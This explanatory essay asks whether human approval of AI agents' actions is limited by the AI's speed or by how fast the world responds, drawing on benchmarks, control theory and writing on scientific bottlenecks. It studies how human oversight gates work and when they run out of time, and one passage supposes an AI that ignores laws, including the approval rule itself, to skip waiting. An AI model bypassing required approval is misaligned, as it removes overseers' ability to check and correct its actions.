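# Whether the World's Speed or the AI's Speed Limits Human Approval

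## The claim: the speed of thought and the speed of the world

Human approval is a rule that a person must consent before an action takes effect. Companies apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Before an agent deletes a database or sends a payment, it stops and asks a person. People need seconds or minutes to read and answer a request, and a computer can do a lot in that time. Many people conclude that an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than its supervisors cannot wait for their consent.

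Whether that follows depends on what the AI is doing. Suppose an AI in a biology laboratory takes a few seconds to design an experiment on cultured cells, which then have to grow. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the wait for cultures and chemical reactions at days or even weeks, "with no obvious way to speed it up". A reviewer who spends an hour on the design adds only an hour to that wait. Now suppose an AI guarding a company's network detects an intruder, who will move on to other machines unless someone cuts off the compromised one within minutes. After that, cutting it off achieves nothing, so a reviewer who takes an hour to approve it has in effect refused.

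The purest form of the worry goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes a "speed superintelligence", a mind that can do what a human mind does, only much faster. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, it watches the cup fall towards the carpet for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes a little under half a second, so the mind would experience it as about an hour and a quarter rather than several hours.) If a human reviewer took five minutes to answer, the mind would wait 50,000 minutes of its own time, or about five weeks.

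The five-week wait for the reviewer is long only on the mind's own clock. On that clock, the mind also waits about 82 years for the cells if they need three days. In ordinary time, the reviewer adds five minutes to those three days, or roughly a tenth of one per cent.

The time available for human approval depends mostly on how fast the world responds, and only partly on how fast the AI thinks. *Cognitive speed* here means how fast a system reads, plans and decides, measured in clock time and compared with a person doing the same work. The *environmental clock* is how long the world takes to respond to an action, or to change so much that a pending decision no longer matters. The *approval window* is the time from when a proposal is ready until the last moment when acting on it would still work. Approval is possible when the *approval delay*, the time a request waits for a reviewer plus the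 time the reviewer takes, is no longer than that window.

In the network case, the intruder determines how long the defenders have to respond. Suppose they have ten minutes. An AI that works out its response in twenty seconds leaves a person more than nine and a half minutes to review it, while a human analyst who needs eight minutes leaves a colleague two. Faster thinking by the defender therefore increases the time for review, while faster thinking by the intruder reduces it, because the intruder is part of the defender's environment.

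Hardly anyone states this argument whole. Its parts lie scattered through writing on AI, control engineering, finance, safety engineering and computer security.

### Consent and veto

"Human in the loop" can describe a person who must sign before anything happens or one who monitors the process and can stop it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by the person's causal role. A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and *on* the loop if the process runs to its end by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch.

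An older scale of automation ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves; at level six, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between these levels. Human approval, as defined above, is a gate, and in their scheme a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it has become.

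The difference between a gate and a switch matters most when the person is late. With a gate, nothing happens until they respond, which does little harm to the cell experiment but ruins the defence of the network. With a switch, the action goes through unexamined, so the intruder is shut out, but an innocent customer may be too. A sixty-second veto gives no protection if the supervisor is away.

One machine can combine several arrangements. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch). The same car brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment, though the driver may be able to set the brakes' sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand. This is *pre-authorisation*, in which people approve rules or limits in advance and the system applies them without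 asking again. Human organisations use it too. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, notes that a shop employee can stop a thief at once because the company decided how to handle theft months or years earlier. A *circuit breaker* is a related device that triggers an automatic pause when a measurement crosses a preset threshold.

Baum and Laux suggest that the speed, opacity and scale of AI agents may make supervision during or after an action insufficient, while limits set in advance remain workable. They leave developing this idea to later work.

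An approver with enough time may still not be careful. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". Their study, which shares an author with the taxonomy, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors complained most about repetition and never seeing whether their corrections mattered. This is weak evidence about approval under time pressure, because there were only eight tutors and they read logs after the event, but it does show that review can become tedious even when nobody is in a hurry.

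### How fast current systems are

The usual measure of a language model's speed is the number of *tokens* it produces per second. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Adults read silently at around four words a second, or about five tokens.

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* compares the speeds of more than 250 models and lists the strongest at roughly 80 to 100 tokens per second. Special hardware is much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on chips from Cerebras. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported a test of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, on Cerebras chips.

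| Model and setting | Tokens per second | Multiple of human reading speed (approximate) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, strongest setting | 79 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high setting | 83 | 17 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5, strongest setting | 97 | 19 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 150 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 200 | VentureBeat |
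| Celeris-1, fastest on the leaderboard | 1,663 | 330 | Artificial Analysis |

Against human writing the multiples are larger, since a quick typist manages perhaps one word a second. Claude Opus 5.5 produces about 70.

Amodei's essay assumes that a powerful AI will take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this range on the systems of 2024, which read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps twenty. He also noted that larger models run more slowly and better chips speed them up, and that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. Two years later, ordinary models still produce plain output at speeds within his range, while the special hardware exceeds it. No figure in the table is near 10,000.

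Tokens per second do not measure how long a decision takes, however, because current models write out long hidden reasoning before they answer. On the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 at its strongest setting took about 644 seconds, nearly eleven minutes, to begin its reply. GPT-6 Astra took about four minutes at its strongest setting and two seconds at its low one, but its score on the site's intelligence index fell from 57 to 43 at the low setting. In the ten-minute intrusion, Claude at its strongest setting would use up the whole period before any human saw a proposal. The defender may therefore have to choose between a better-considered plan and one that a person has time to check.

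Faster hardware eases that choice. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* lists security response among the service's intended uses and advertises up to fourteen times the standard speed. If generating the text takes most of the eleven minutes, a fourteenfold gain would cut the wait to about a minute, and the reviewer could use the time saved.

An AI's cognitive speed also depends on what its operator buys. Kimi K2.6 ran 23 times faster on the Cerebras chips than at the median provider, with the same abilities. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that gives up to 2.5 times the output speed at double the price. The fastest models are seldom the most capable. K2 Horizon 375B ranks second on the leaderboard for speed, at 681 tokens per second, but scores 18 on the intelligence index, where the leader scores 59.

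These figures will go out of date. A commenter in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that the essay appears to assume AIs will be perhaps 100 times faster than people for five to ten years, when they might become radically faster and more numerous. If the commenter is right, an argument for human approval that relies on today's multiples will soon fail. An argument about the environmental clock has to hold at any cognitive speed. The cells in the laboratory would take three days whether the planner ran at 100 times human speed or at 10,000.

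### Why a chip's clock rate misleads

People also cite much larger multiples, most of which come from comparing hardware. Synapses in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Bostrom lists components ten million times faster than neurons among the advantages of a digital mind, a figure that is easily mistaken for a speed of thought.

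*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from 2024, explains why a chip's clock speed greatly overstates how fast an AI thinks. One tick of the clock lasts a billionth of a second, which is too short to complete any useful piece of thinking. Language models work mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers. On the A100, a standard AI chip of the time, each multiplication took at least 4.5 millionths of a second, and one that used the chip efficiently took about 100 millionths. A typical model has around 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication must wait for the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 millionths of a second take 20 thousandths of a second per token, or 50 tokens per second.

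The post calls that rate "not too far from human reading speed", but 50 tokens a second is about ten times as fast as most people read. The post also goes too far in concluding that there was no meaningful sense in which models thought faster than people. It relies on an estimate of the brain's total computing capacity, whereas a reviewer cares how long a piece of work takes. Newer hardware has since exceeded the limit of 50, as the table shows, because it completes the chain sooner. But the chain still keeps output many orders of magnitude below the clock rate.

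Two commenters on the post discussed whether Bostrom's mind could be built but did not settle the matter. One estimated that hardware with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times faster than the brain, but would need some 310,000 times as much silicon for a model the size of GPT-3.5. The other replied that signals take time to cross that much silicon, so the clock would have to run slower. The first commenter conceded that such speed would be of little use to a robot, because its limbs cannot move that fast and its cameras cannot collect light that fast.

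### One fast copy and many copies

A chip that needs 20 milliseconds for one token can work on many users' tokens in that time, so companies can run thousands of copies of a model much more easily than they can run one copy thousands of times faster. Amodei expects millions of copies, each running at 10 to 100 times human speed. Multiplying the two numbers would wrongly suggest a single mind hundreds of millions of times faster than a person.

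Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence from a collective one, made up of many smaller minds that work together. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they work out a clever way to divide the search. Adding copies of a mind helps with work that can be split into parts, but it helps much less under *serial dependence*, where each step needs the result of the one before.

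Faster thinking and more copies affect the approver differently. If each experiment in the laboratory depends on the last, a single planner asks for approval once every three days, however fast it thinks. If a thousand experiments are independent and the laboratory has room for them, a thousand copies can plan them all and send a thousand requests in one morning. This raises *decision volume*, the number of approval requests that arrive per hour. The reviewer still has days to decide on each request but may not have time for all of them.

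## How to work out the time available for approval

Some actions leave a reviewer days to decide and others leave seconds, and a subtraction shows how much time there is. Suppose that something has gone wrong and the damage will become irreversible at a known time. Before then, someone or something must notice the problem, plan a response, obtain approval and carry the response out. The approval window is what remains of the deadline after the steps other than approval:

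*approval window = deadline − detection time − planning time − execution time*

All of these are in ordinary clock time, and the deadline counts from the moment the problem begins.

### When the world sets a deadline

If a deadline is 60 minutes away, and detecting the problem and carrying out the response take 5 minutes each, 50 minutes remain for planning and approval. A planner who needs 40 minutes leaves 10 for approval. A planner 100 times faster needs 24 seconds and leaves 49.6 minutes. A reviewer who takes 20 minutes would miss the deadline in the first case and have almost 30 minutes to spare in the second. Faster planning therefore leaves more time for approval when the deadline is external.

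The time gained from a faster planner soon levels off. A planner 10 times faster than the original leaves 46 minutes for approval, but going from 100 to 10,000 times faster adds only about 24 seconds. The window can never exceed 50 minutes, because detection and execution take 10 minutes of the 60-minute deadline. If the deadline were 8 minutes, even an instant planner could not respond in time, with or without a reviewer.

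Thinking faster does little to shorten detection and execution. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) discusses the physical reasons. A sensor that takes readings more often collects less light or sound in each one, so above some rate noise drowns out the signal. Motors and valves respond slowly, and large ones are generally slower than small ones.

Waiting for information can take longer than planning or review. Sandberg argues that "decisions cannot rationally happen faster than there is information to decide upon", so a system that acts sooner accepts a greater chance of being wrong. In one of his examples, oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a message marking forty years since the Yom Kippur War. Trading programs reacted within moments, without time to check what the message meant. An AI that finishes its plan before the confirming evidence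 arrives has to wait anyway, so a reviewer can read the plan in the meantime.

The subtraction leaves much less time for approval when the environment speeds up along with the planner. Sandberg's remark that nothing changes if a controller and the thing it controls both speed up holds only if every part of the controller speeds up, and a human reviewer does not. Suppose the deadline, detection, planning and execution in the 60-minute example all become 100 times shorter. The deadline falls to 36 seconds, and the window for approval falls from 10 minutes to 6 seconds. The machine can still meet the deadline, but the reviewer no longer has time to read the request. The shorter deadline creates this danger when the environment consists of other fast computers.

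Longer thinking can use up the time available for approval, as in the ten-minute intrusion, and the delay is a disadvantage even when nobody reviews the plan. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) studied this delay in simulated high-frequency trading and a fighting game, where larger models make better decisions but respond later, and argued that the best choice balances decision quality and speed.

The approval delay usually varies, so its average is a poor guide. If reviewers typically answer in 5 minutes but take longer than 10 on one request in ten, a 10-minute window will be too short 10% of the time. Nights, holidays and a queue of other requests raise that failure rate.

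Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants and refineries have long made the same calculation. In the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, *process safety time* is the time between a failure that could lead to a hazardous event and the event itself, if nothing intervenes. It corresponds to the deadline in the formula, and the approval window is the part of it that a person can use.

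Suppose the cooling pump on a reactor fails and the vessel will rupture 20 minutes later. The temperature sensor takes 2 minutes to register the change, an emergency valve takes 1 minute to open, and the contents take another 3 minutes to stop heating. That leaves 14 minutes for diagnosis and approval. A common rule of thumb limits the whole safety response to half the process safety time, here 10 minutes, to cover errors in the estimate. That leaves only 4 minutes for diagnosis and approval. When the remaining time is too short for an operator, engineers install an automatic shutdown. This is a case of pre-authorisation, because they set the trigger temperature in advance.

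The method depends on knowing the deadline. Plant engineers can use a vessel's design and the chemistry inside it to estimate when it will rupture. A company that finds an intruder in its network cannot know when the intruder will move on, so it has to plan for the shortest time that seems likely. A wrong guess can ruin the calculation even if the company has measured everything else accurately.

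### When delay only costs time

Many actions have no deadline. A laboratory that runs an experiment on Thursday instead of Tuesday loses two days and nothing more. What matters then is how much of the work's total time goes to approval. If the work is a repeated cycle in which the AI thinks, a person approves and the world responds, approval's share of the cycle is:

*share = approval time ÷ (thinking time + environment time + approval time)*

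The table shows what happens in two examples when thinking time falls to zero. In the first, a laboratory experiment runs for 5 days and approval takes 4 hours. In the second, a software test runs for 1 minute and approval takes 10 minutes.

| Work | Thinking | Environment | Approval | Approval's share | Gain in speed from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment, slow thinker | 40 hours | 120 hours | 4 hours | 2.4% | 1.03 times |
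| Experiment, instant thinker | 0 | 120 hours | 4 hours | 3.2% | 1.03 times |
| Software test, slow thinker | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 14% | 1.16 times |
| Software test, instant thinker | 0 | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 91% | 11 times |

In the laboratory, approval's share of the total time would rise by less than one percentage point even if the AI's thinking took no time, because the experiment takes 120 of the remaining 124 hours. In the software project, the test takes one minute, so without thinking time almost all that remains is the wait for a person. The AI's thinking speed therefore affects approval's share of the time mainly where the environment responds quickly.

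The argument that a fast AI cannot wait for consent is strongest for software. If thinking time falls from 60 minutes to zero, each cycle with approval shortens from 71 minutes to 11, making it about 6.5 times faster. Without approval, the same improvement would make each cycle 61 times faster, so an operator who has paid for the faster AI has reason to resent the reviewer.

Computer scientists call this arithmetic *Amdahl's law*, which gives the most a task can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Sandberg explains it through the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Adding processors cannot make the task take less time than that chain. He notes that a person or the environment can be the slow step, as when developers look for bugs that appear only after long use.

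The formula applies only when the three steps follow one another, but they can often overlap. If a laboratory has to thaw and grow a cell line for a week before an experiment, a reviewer can read the design during that week without adding any delay. A reviewer can also approve several cycles at once. Spending 10 minutes to approve a plan for twenty one-minute tests takes up a third of the total time, compared with 91% if each test gets its own 10-minute approval. However, the reviewer must then be willing to approve later tests before seeing the results of earlier ones.

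Approval that takes up a large share of the cycle is expensive, but it can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough harm. Suppose an hour's delay costs the laboratory $500 and one design in a hundred would destroy equipment worth $300,000. A 4-hour review then costs $2,000, and the expected loss without review is $3,000 per experiment, so the review pays for itself if the reviewer catches at least two out of three dangerous designs. A 10-minute review of a harmless software test may not be worth even its small cost, but a review that prevents the deletion of a customer database probably is.

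### Repeated corrections under delay

A single deadline is enough when one action can solve the problem. Other problems need repeated correction, such as a ship that drifts off course or a reactor whose temperature tends to rise out of control. Each correction is based on a measurement that is already old when the correction takes effect, and waiting for a person to approve it makes the measurement older still.

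Sandberg describes a *cybernetic feedback shift*, a sudden change in a system's behavior when its controller becomes fast enough to keep it stable. A slow helmsman makes the boat sway from side to side, because it has already turned by the time he reacts and he oversteers, while a faster helmsman can hold the course. The shift also works in reverse, and a controller that can no longer keep up may be worse than none.

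Sandberg explains this in words, and a simple equation shows where the threshold lies. Let *x* be the deviation from the desired state, such as the number of degrees by which a reactor is too hot. Left alone, *x* grows at rate *a*, so a larger deviation grows faster. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with strength *k*, but it acts on a reading that is *τ* old:

*rate of change of x = a × x(now) − k × x(τ ago)*

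If *k* is smaller than *a*, the correction is too weak and the deviation keeps growing. If *k* is too large, the controller keeps pushing after the deviation has shrunk, because it is still acting on the old reading, and the deviation overshoots and swings wider each time. A workable value of *k*, if one exists, lies between these extremes.

At the upper edge of the workable range, the deviation swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. Substituting such a wave into the equation, with *ω* for how fast it swings, gives two conditions: *k* cos(*ωτ*) = *a* and *k* sin(*ωτ*) = *ω*. Dividing one by the other gives tan(*ωτ*) = *ω*/*a*, which rearranges to:

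*tan(ωτ) ÷ (ωτ) = 1 ÷ (aτ)*

The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is greater than 1 and the equation has a solution only if *a* times *τ* is less than 1. As *aτ* approaches 1, the workable range shrinks to nothing. Once *aτ* reaches 1, no strength of proportional correction will stabilise the system.

A quantity that grows at rate *a* doubles every 0.693/*a*, so the whole delay, from measurement to effect, must be less than about 1.44 doubling times to meet the condition.

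In practice the delay must be well under the theoretical limit. At a delay of about a third of a doubling time (*aτ* = 0.25), any correction rate between 1 and 5.7 times the growth rate will work. At 1.3 doubling times the upper limit falls to 1.17 times the growth rate, so an operator who misjudges the growth by a fifth may lose control. Delays also vary from one correction to the next, and a reviewer's delay varies more than most.

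Suppose a fault is spreading through a company's computers and doubles in size every 30 minutes, so the limit on the delay is about 43 minutes. With the earlier figures of 5 minutes to detect, 40 to plan and 5 to execute, the delay is 50 minutes, and the response fails even with no time spent on approval. An AI that plans 100 times faster cuts the delay to 10.4 minutes. If the company keeps the total delay to half the limit for safety, the reviewer has about 11 minutes to approve each correction.

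If the fault instead doubled every 5 minutes, the limit would be about 7 minutes. Detection and execution alone would take longer than that, so faster planning could not help.

The threshold of 1.44 doubling times applies when each correction is proportional to an old reading. A controller with a good model of the process can do better by estimating where the process will be when the correction takes effect and correcting for that. A fast AI could do the same and ask a person to approve the response that will be right in ten minutes. But a forecast cannot account for disturbances that have not happened yet, and any new one grows unchecked throughout the delay. After 1.44 doubling times, it is about 2.7 times its original size.

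Organisations faced this problem long before computers. Sandberg observes that an empire cannot hold a province if rebels there can dig in before troops arrive from the capital. One remedy is a form of pre-authorisation, in which the central government lets local governors respond without waiting for the capital.

### Tests in games that keep running

Researchers have measured how much delay hurts an AI agent's performance by letting a video game run on while the agent decides what to do. None of these tests included a human approver, but a move that arrives ten seconds late is equally late whether the agent spent that time thinking or waiting for consent. The results therefore give some idea of how much waiting for approval would hurt performance in similar settings.

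In a small early experiment, GPT-3.5 played the strategy game StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, build armies and attack each other without taking turns. GPT-3.5, one of the first OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, received the state of the game as text and replied with a list of orders. It took about 6 seconds to answer on average, and its queued orders continued to run in the meantime. The experimenter added delay to its answers and ran ten games at each length of delay against the weakest built-in opponent.

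GPT-3.5 won all ten games with no added delay and all ten when the experimenter added 100% to its response time. It won nine at 200%, seven at 300%, two at 400% and none at 500%, when an answer took about 37 seconds. With only ten games at each delay, the difference between ten wins and seven could be chance, but the fall from ten to none is unlikely to be. The model's orders often suited the situation it had seen, but the enemy had moved on by the time they took effect.

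A commenter objected that the model had never learned to play at such a handicap. A slow player that knew it was slow would build automatic defences, concentrate on its economy and avoid quick skirmishes. The experiment therefore understates what a slowed AI could do, which is a serious fault if anyone uses it to argue that slowing an AI makes it safe. The commenter suggested training agents from scratch at many different speeds in a much simpler game. The experimenter replied that the objection might hold for models whose skill comes mostly from training, but that later models, which reason at length before answering, might work out for themselves that they were too slow and change their strategy.

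Later work supports the commenter on training. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on simplified versions of Snake and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. They measured time in tokens, and the game moved on after the model had produced a set number of them, whether or not it had chosen a move. When that number fell from 400 to 50, agents trained with the game paused lost at least 97% of their score. Agents trained under gradually rising time pressure lost 18%, or 31% on tasks they had not met in training. In one unfamiliar Frogger task at the fastest setting, the agents trained under time pressure won 69% of games, while the others lost every game because a car hit them while they were still reasoning.

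The experiment covers one small model and two simple games, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere. It does suggest that an organisation that knows its approvals take ten minutes can prepare for the delay, and will do better than one that adds the same delay to a system built without it.

Test results give less support to the experimenter's hope that reasoning models would adapt unaided. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of agents in three games, including a snake game and one where two cooks must cooperate in a kitchen. An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 when each step of the game allowed 32,000 tokens of thought, and 0.05 when it allowed 4,000. At the speed measured for the DeepSeek models tested, those steps correspond to about 25 minutes and 3 minutes. The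 AI's own thinking used up the time. A human reviewer could easily have kept pace with the game, since few people would need three minutes to decide which way a snake should turn.

Newer models have the same difficulty in faster games. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of permitted moves in about half a second. When the games paused for each answer, Sol did better in five of the six types. When they kept running, Jev scored 13.5 points out of 100 and Sol scored 1.5.

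### Which games punish a late move

The tests so far show that delay can do harm, but the time available for approval depends on what the world does during the delay. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoPILOT* by sorting 120 browser games according to what happened when the player did nothing for 60 seconds. In 40 "hostile" games, such as a shooter where enemies destroy an idle ship, the player risked losing. In 40 "benign" games, the world kept moving but did the player no harm. In the other 40, which were turn-based, nothing changed until the player moved.

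GPT-6.1 Sol played every game in three trials with the clock stopped while it thought and three with the clock running. At first it could make only one move per answer, and a typical answer took about 6 seconds. Zhao and colleagues then also let it write a list of moves or a short program that kept playing by itself. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Type of game | One move per answer, clock stopped | One move per answer, clock running | Can write programs, clock stopped | Can write programs, clock running |
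|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 56.7 | 16.7 | 73.3 | 62.5 |
| Benign | 55.8 | 37.5 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Turn-based | 55.8 | 60.8 | 82.5 | 83.3 |

With one move per answer, the model did 40 points worse in the hostile games when the clock was running, and 18 points worse in the benign ones, where each game had a limited total time and slow play used it up. In the turn-based games it did no worse with the clock running, and the small rise is probably chance. The model and its speed were the same throughout, so the difference comes from the environment. The hostile games resemble the intruder in the network, and the benign ones resemble work where the only harm from delay is lost time. In the turn-based games, a reviewer could take as long as the budget allowed.

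Letting the model write programs recovered most of the loss. A program reacted to the screen about every 0.4 seconds, and the model only had to write it and replace it when it stopped working. Zhao and colleagues also simulated different rates of text generation on the hostile and benign games. The set-up with programs won 55.0% of games at 10 tokens per second and 63.8% at 200. The one-move set-up won only 38.8% even at 200, which suggests that making the AI write faster helps much less than letting it prepare its actions in advance. When Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned more, its success rate in real time rose from 53.3% to 69.2% if it could write programs, but only from 30.0% to 36.7% if it could not.

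These programs resemble pre-authorised rules less than the table suggests, because a player who lost could start the game again. Without restarts, the set-up with programs won only 11.7% of hostile games, against 8.3% for the one-move set-up. With up to 20 restarts, the set-up with programs won 54.2%, so much of its success came from losing, correcting the program and trying again. A company cannot replay an attack after an intruder has stolen its database, so anyone who relies on advance rules needs to test them where failure does no harm.

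Pan and colleagues used the slower model, GPT-6.1 Sol, only outside live play. It studied Jev's failures between games, tried corrections with the game paused and wrote instructions for Jev to follow later. They adopted new instructions only if these raised Jev's score on one set of games, then measured the result on a separate set. Two rounds of teaching lifted Jev's average on the separate set from 13.5 points to 24.2 out of 100, which is still a poor score. Human review of such instructions could take hours without delaying any moves.

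Delay also does less harm when the opponent is delayed too. *OmniGameArena* (2026) tested agents in two-player matches that counted thinking time against the game clock. GPT-5.5 remained the strongest player even though it took about 16 seconds per decision and the others took 4 to 7. Its games had less action and ended in draws more often. The paper's explanation is that both players faced the same delay, which narrowed the gaps between them without changing their order.

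*ROAR* (2026), a benchmark of multiplayer shooting games, found that every model's average score was lower in real time, and that scores fell most in the games that required teamwork. But two of the weaker models kept or slightly improved their scores in the competitive games. This means that an approval rule binding all the competitors in a market harms each of them less than a rule that binds only one.

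*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on people. It tested 12 AI models and 27 human volunteers on 50 timed tasks. Twenty were games, and thirty took place on imitation websites, such as winning an auction before it closed or booking a seat before someone else took it. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped while it thought and 14% when the clock kept running.

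In the games, the volunteers acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. The volunteers succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best model. But on the websites, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of the tasks and the volunteers completed 7.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules.

Approving a proposal is more like the website tasks than the games, because the approver has to read the proposal, work out what it would do and answer before a deadline. The volunteers were new to the tasks, and a trained reviewer would surely do better. Even so, reaction time is a poor guide to the approval delay, because a person can press a button in under a second but needs far longer to understand what it will do.

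## Experiments, machines and institutions that a fast thinker must wait for

A video game responds to a move within a fraction of a second, but cells, factories and regulators take far longer. An AI system that plans an experiment in seconds may wait weeks for the result.

### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the idea of a *Singularity*, a burst of progress in which machines smarter than people design still smarter ones and soon solve every technical problem. In the story he criticises, a smarter-than-human AI appears on the internet, takes over unused computers within hours, works out how proteins fold in a few hours more and emails orders to laboratories that make custom proteins. Two days later a courier delivers the parts of a microscopic machine that can build better machines. Kelly imagines the AI arriving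 on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly calls the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything published on the subject, because the answer is not there. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, but denies that results can arrive as fast as thoughts.

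One of his two claims is too strong, because published work sometimes does contain the answer. CRISPR, now the standard tool for editing genes, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Amodei points out that biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize what it could do. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, notes that people had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to show a cell. A smarter reader might have made either connection much earlier.

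Kelly's other claim is that experiments take calendar time, however clever the reader is. After somebody thought of editing genes with CRISPR, the edited cells still had to grow. This is the claim that matters for human approval, because it concerns how long the AI waits between actions.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei expects far more from AI than Kelly does. He thinks it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he rejects the idea that it could transform the world in days, and his reason comes from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, once intelligence is plentiful, something else will be scarce, and he lists five candidates.

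The first limit on a fast thinker is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and so do hardware projects, conversations with people and even existing software. The second is data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. The third is complexity, as in chaotic systems, where small measurement errors grow until they make the forecast useless. If the error in a forecast grows tenfold every week, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only three weeks.

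Because data is scarce and prediction is limited, the AI cannot work out a year of steps in advance and then carry them all out. It has to act, observe and plan again, and each round is a natural point to consult a human reviewer.

Amodei's fourth limit is people. Laws govern clinical trials, habits change slowly, and governments move at their own pace. The fifth is physical law, which caps how fast a signal can travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

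The limit that people set is weaker than the physical ones because it holds only for those who respect it. Amodei assumes an AI that does not want to break laws. An AI that ignored the law, or a criminal using one, would skip the months that a regulator takes but would still have to wait for the cells. An argument for human approval is therefore stronger when the wait is physical. When the wait comes from a rule, the argument assumes that the AI obeys rules, including the rule that requires approval.

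### How long the world takes

The table gives typical durations, and its last column shows how much longer each step takes if it waits one full day for a reviewer. The figure for animal studies comes from OECD testing guidelines, and those for medicines come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, published the chip figure in 2021. The figure for environmental reviews is an average for 2010 to 2018 from the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The chip factory is the first that TSMC built in Arizona. The two rows on cell cultures reflect ordinary laboratory practice.

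| Step | Typical time | Added by a one-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Growing bacteria overnight | 16 hours | 150% |
| A test on human cells | 1 week | 14% |
| Legal wait before a new drug's first US trial in people | 30 days | 3% |
| Making an advanced chip | 14 to 20 weeks | about 1% |
| FDA decision on a priority drug | 6 months | 0.5% |
| Cancer study in rats | 2 years | 0.1% |
| Building a chip factory | 3.5 years | 0.08% |
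| US environmental impact statement | 4.5 years | 0.06% |

Waiting times in biology vary widely. Many bacteria can double in number every 20 minutes, whereas common human cell lines need about a day. A day's review adds little delay to work on rats but greatly slows work on bacteria, so a general rule that biology is slow is too coarse for deciding when to ask a person.

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 340 days after its design was finished, and designing it instantly would have saved only two more days. Chinese researchers released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government scientists settled the design on 13 January. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and a trial of 30,000 people began in late July. Moderna applied to the FDA on 30 November, and the agency authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The FDA's review of the application took 18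 days, about 5% of the time from design to authorisation.

Amodei thinks the vaccines should have taken about two months from start to finish. If so, much of the wait was due to human choices. He also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports this, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. If a trial needs 1,600 patients to detect a small benefit, it needs only about 400 to detect one twice as large. At 100 patients a month, recruitment then takes 4 months instead of 16. An AI that designed better drugs would therefore have a shorter wait, though patients would still need time to respond.

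An AI that needs a permit must wait for the office that grants it, but the same office may also have to review the AI's work. A regulator that has plenty of time with six months for each drug could run short if many more drugs arrived. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid AI progress would force governments to settle large questions far faster than their institutions were built to, though it focuses more on laws and treaties than on single actions.

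### A chain of experiments

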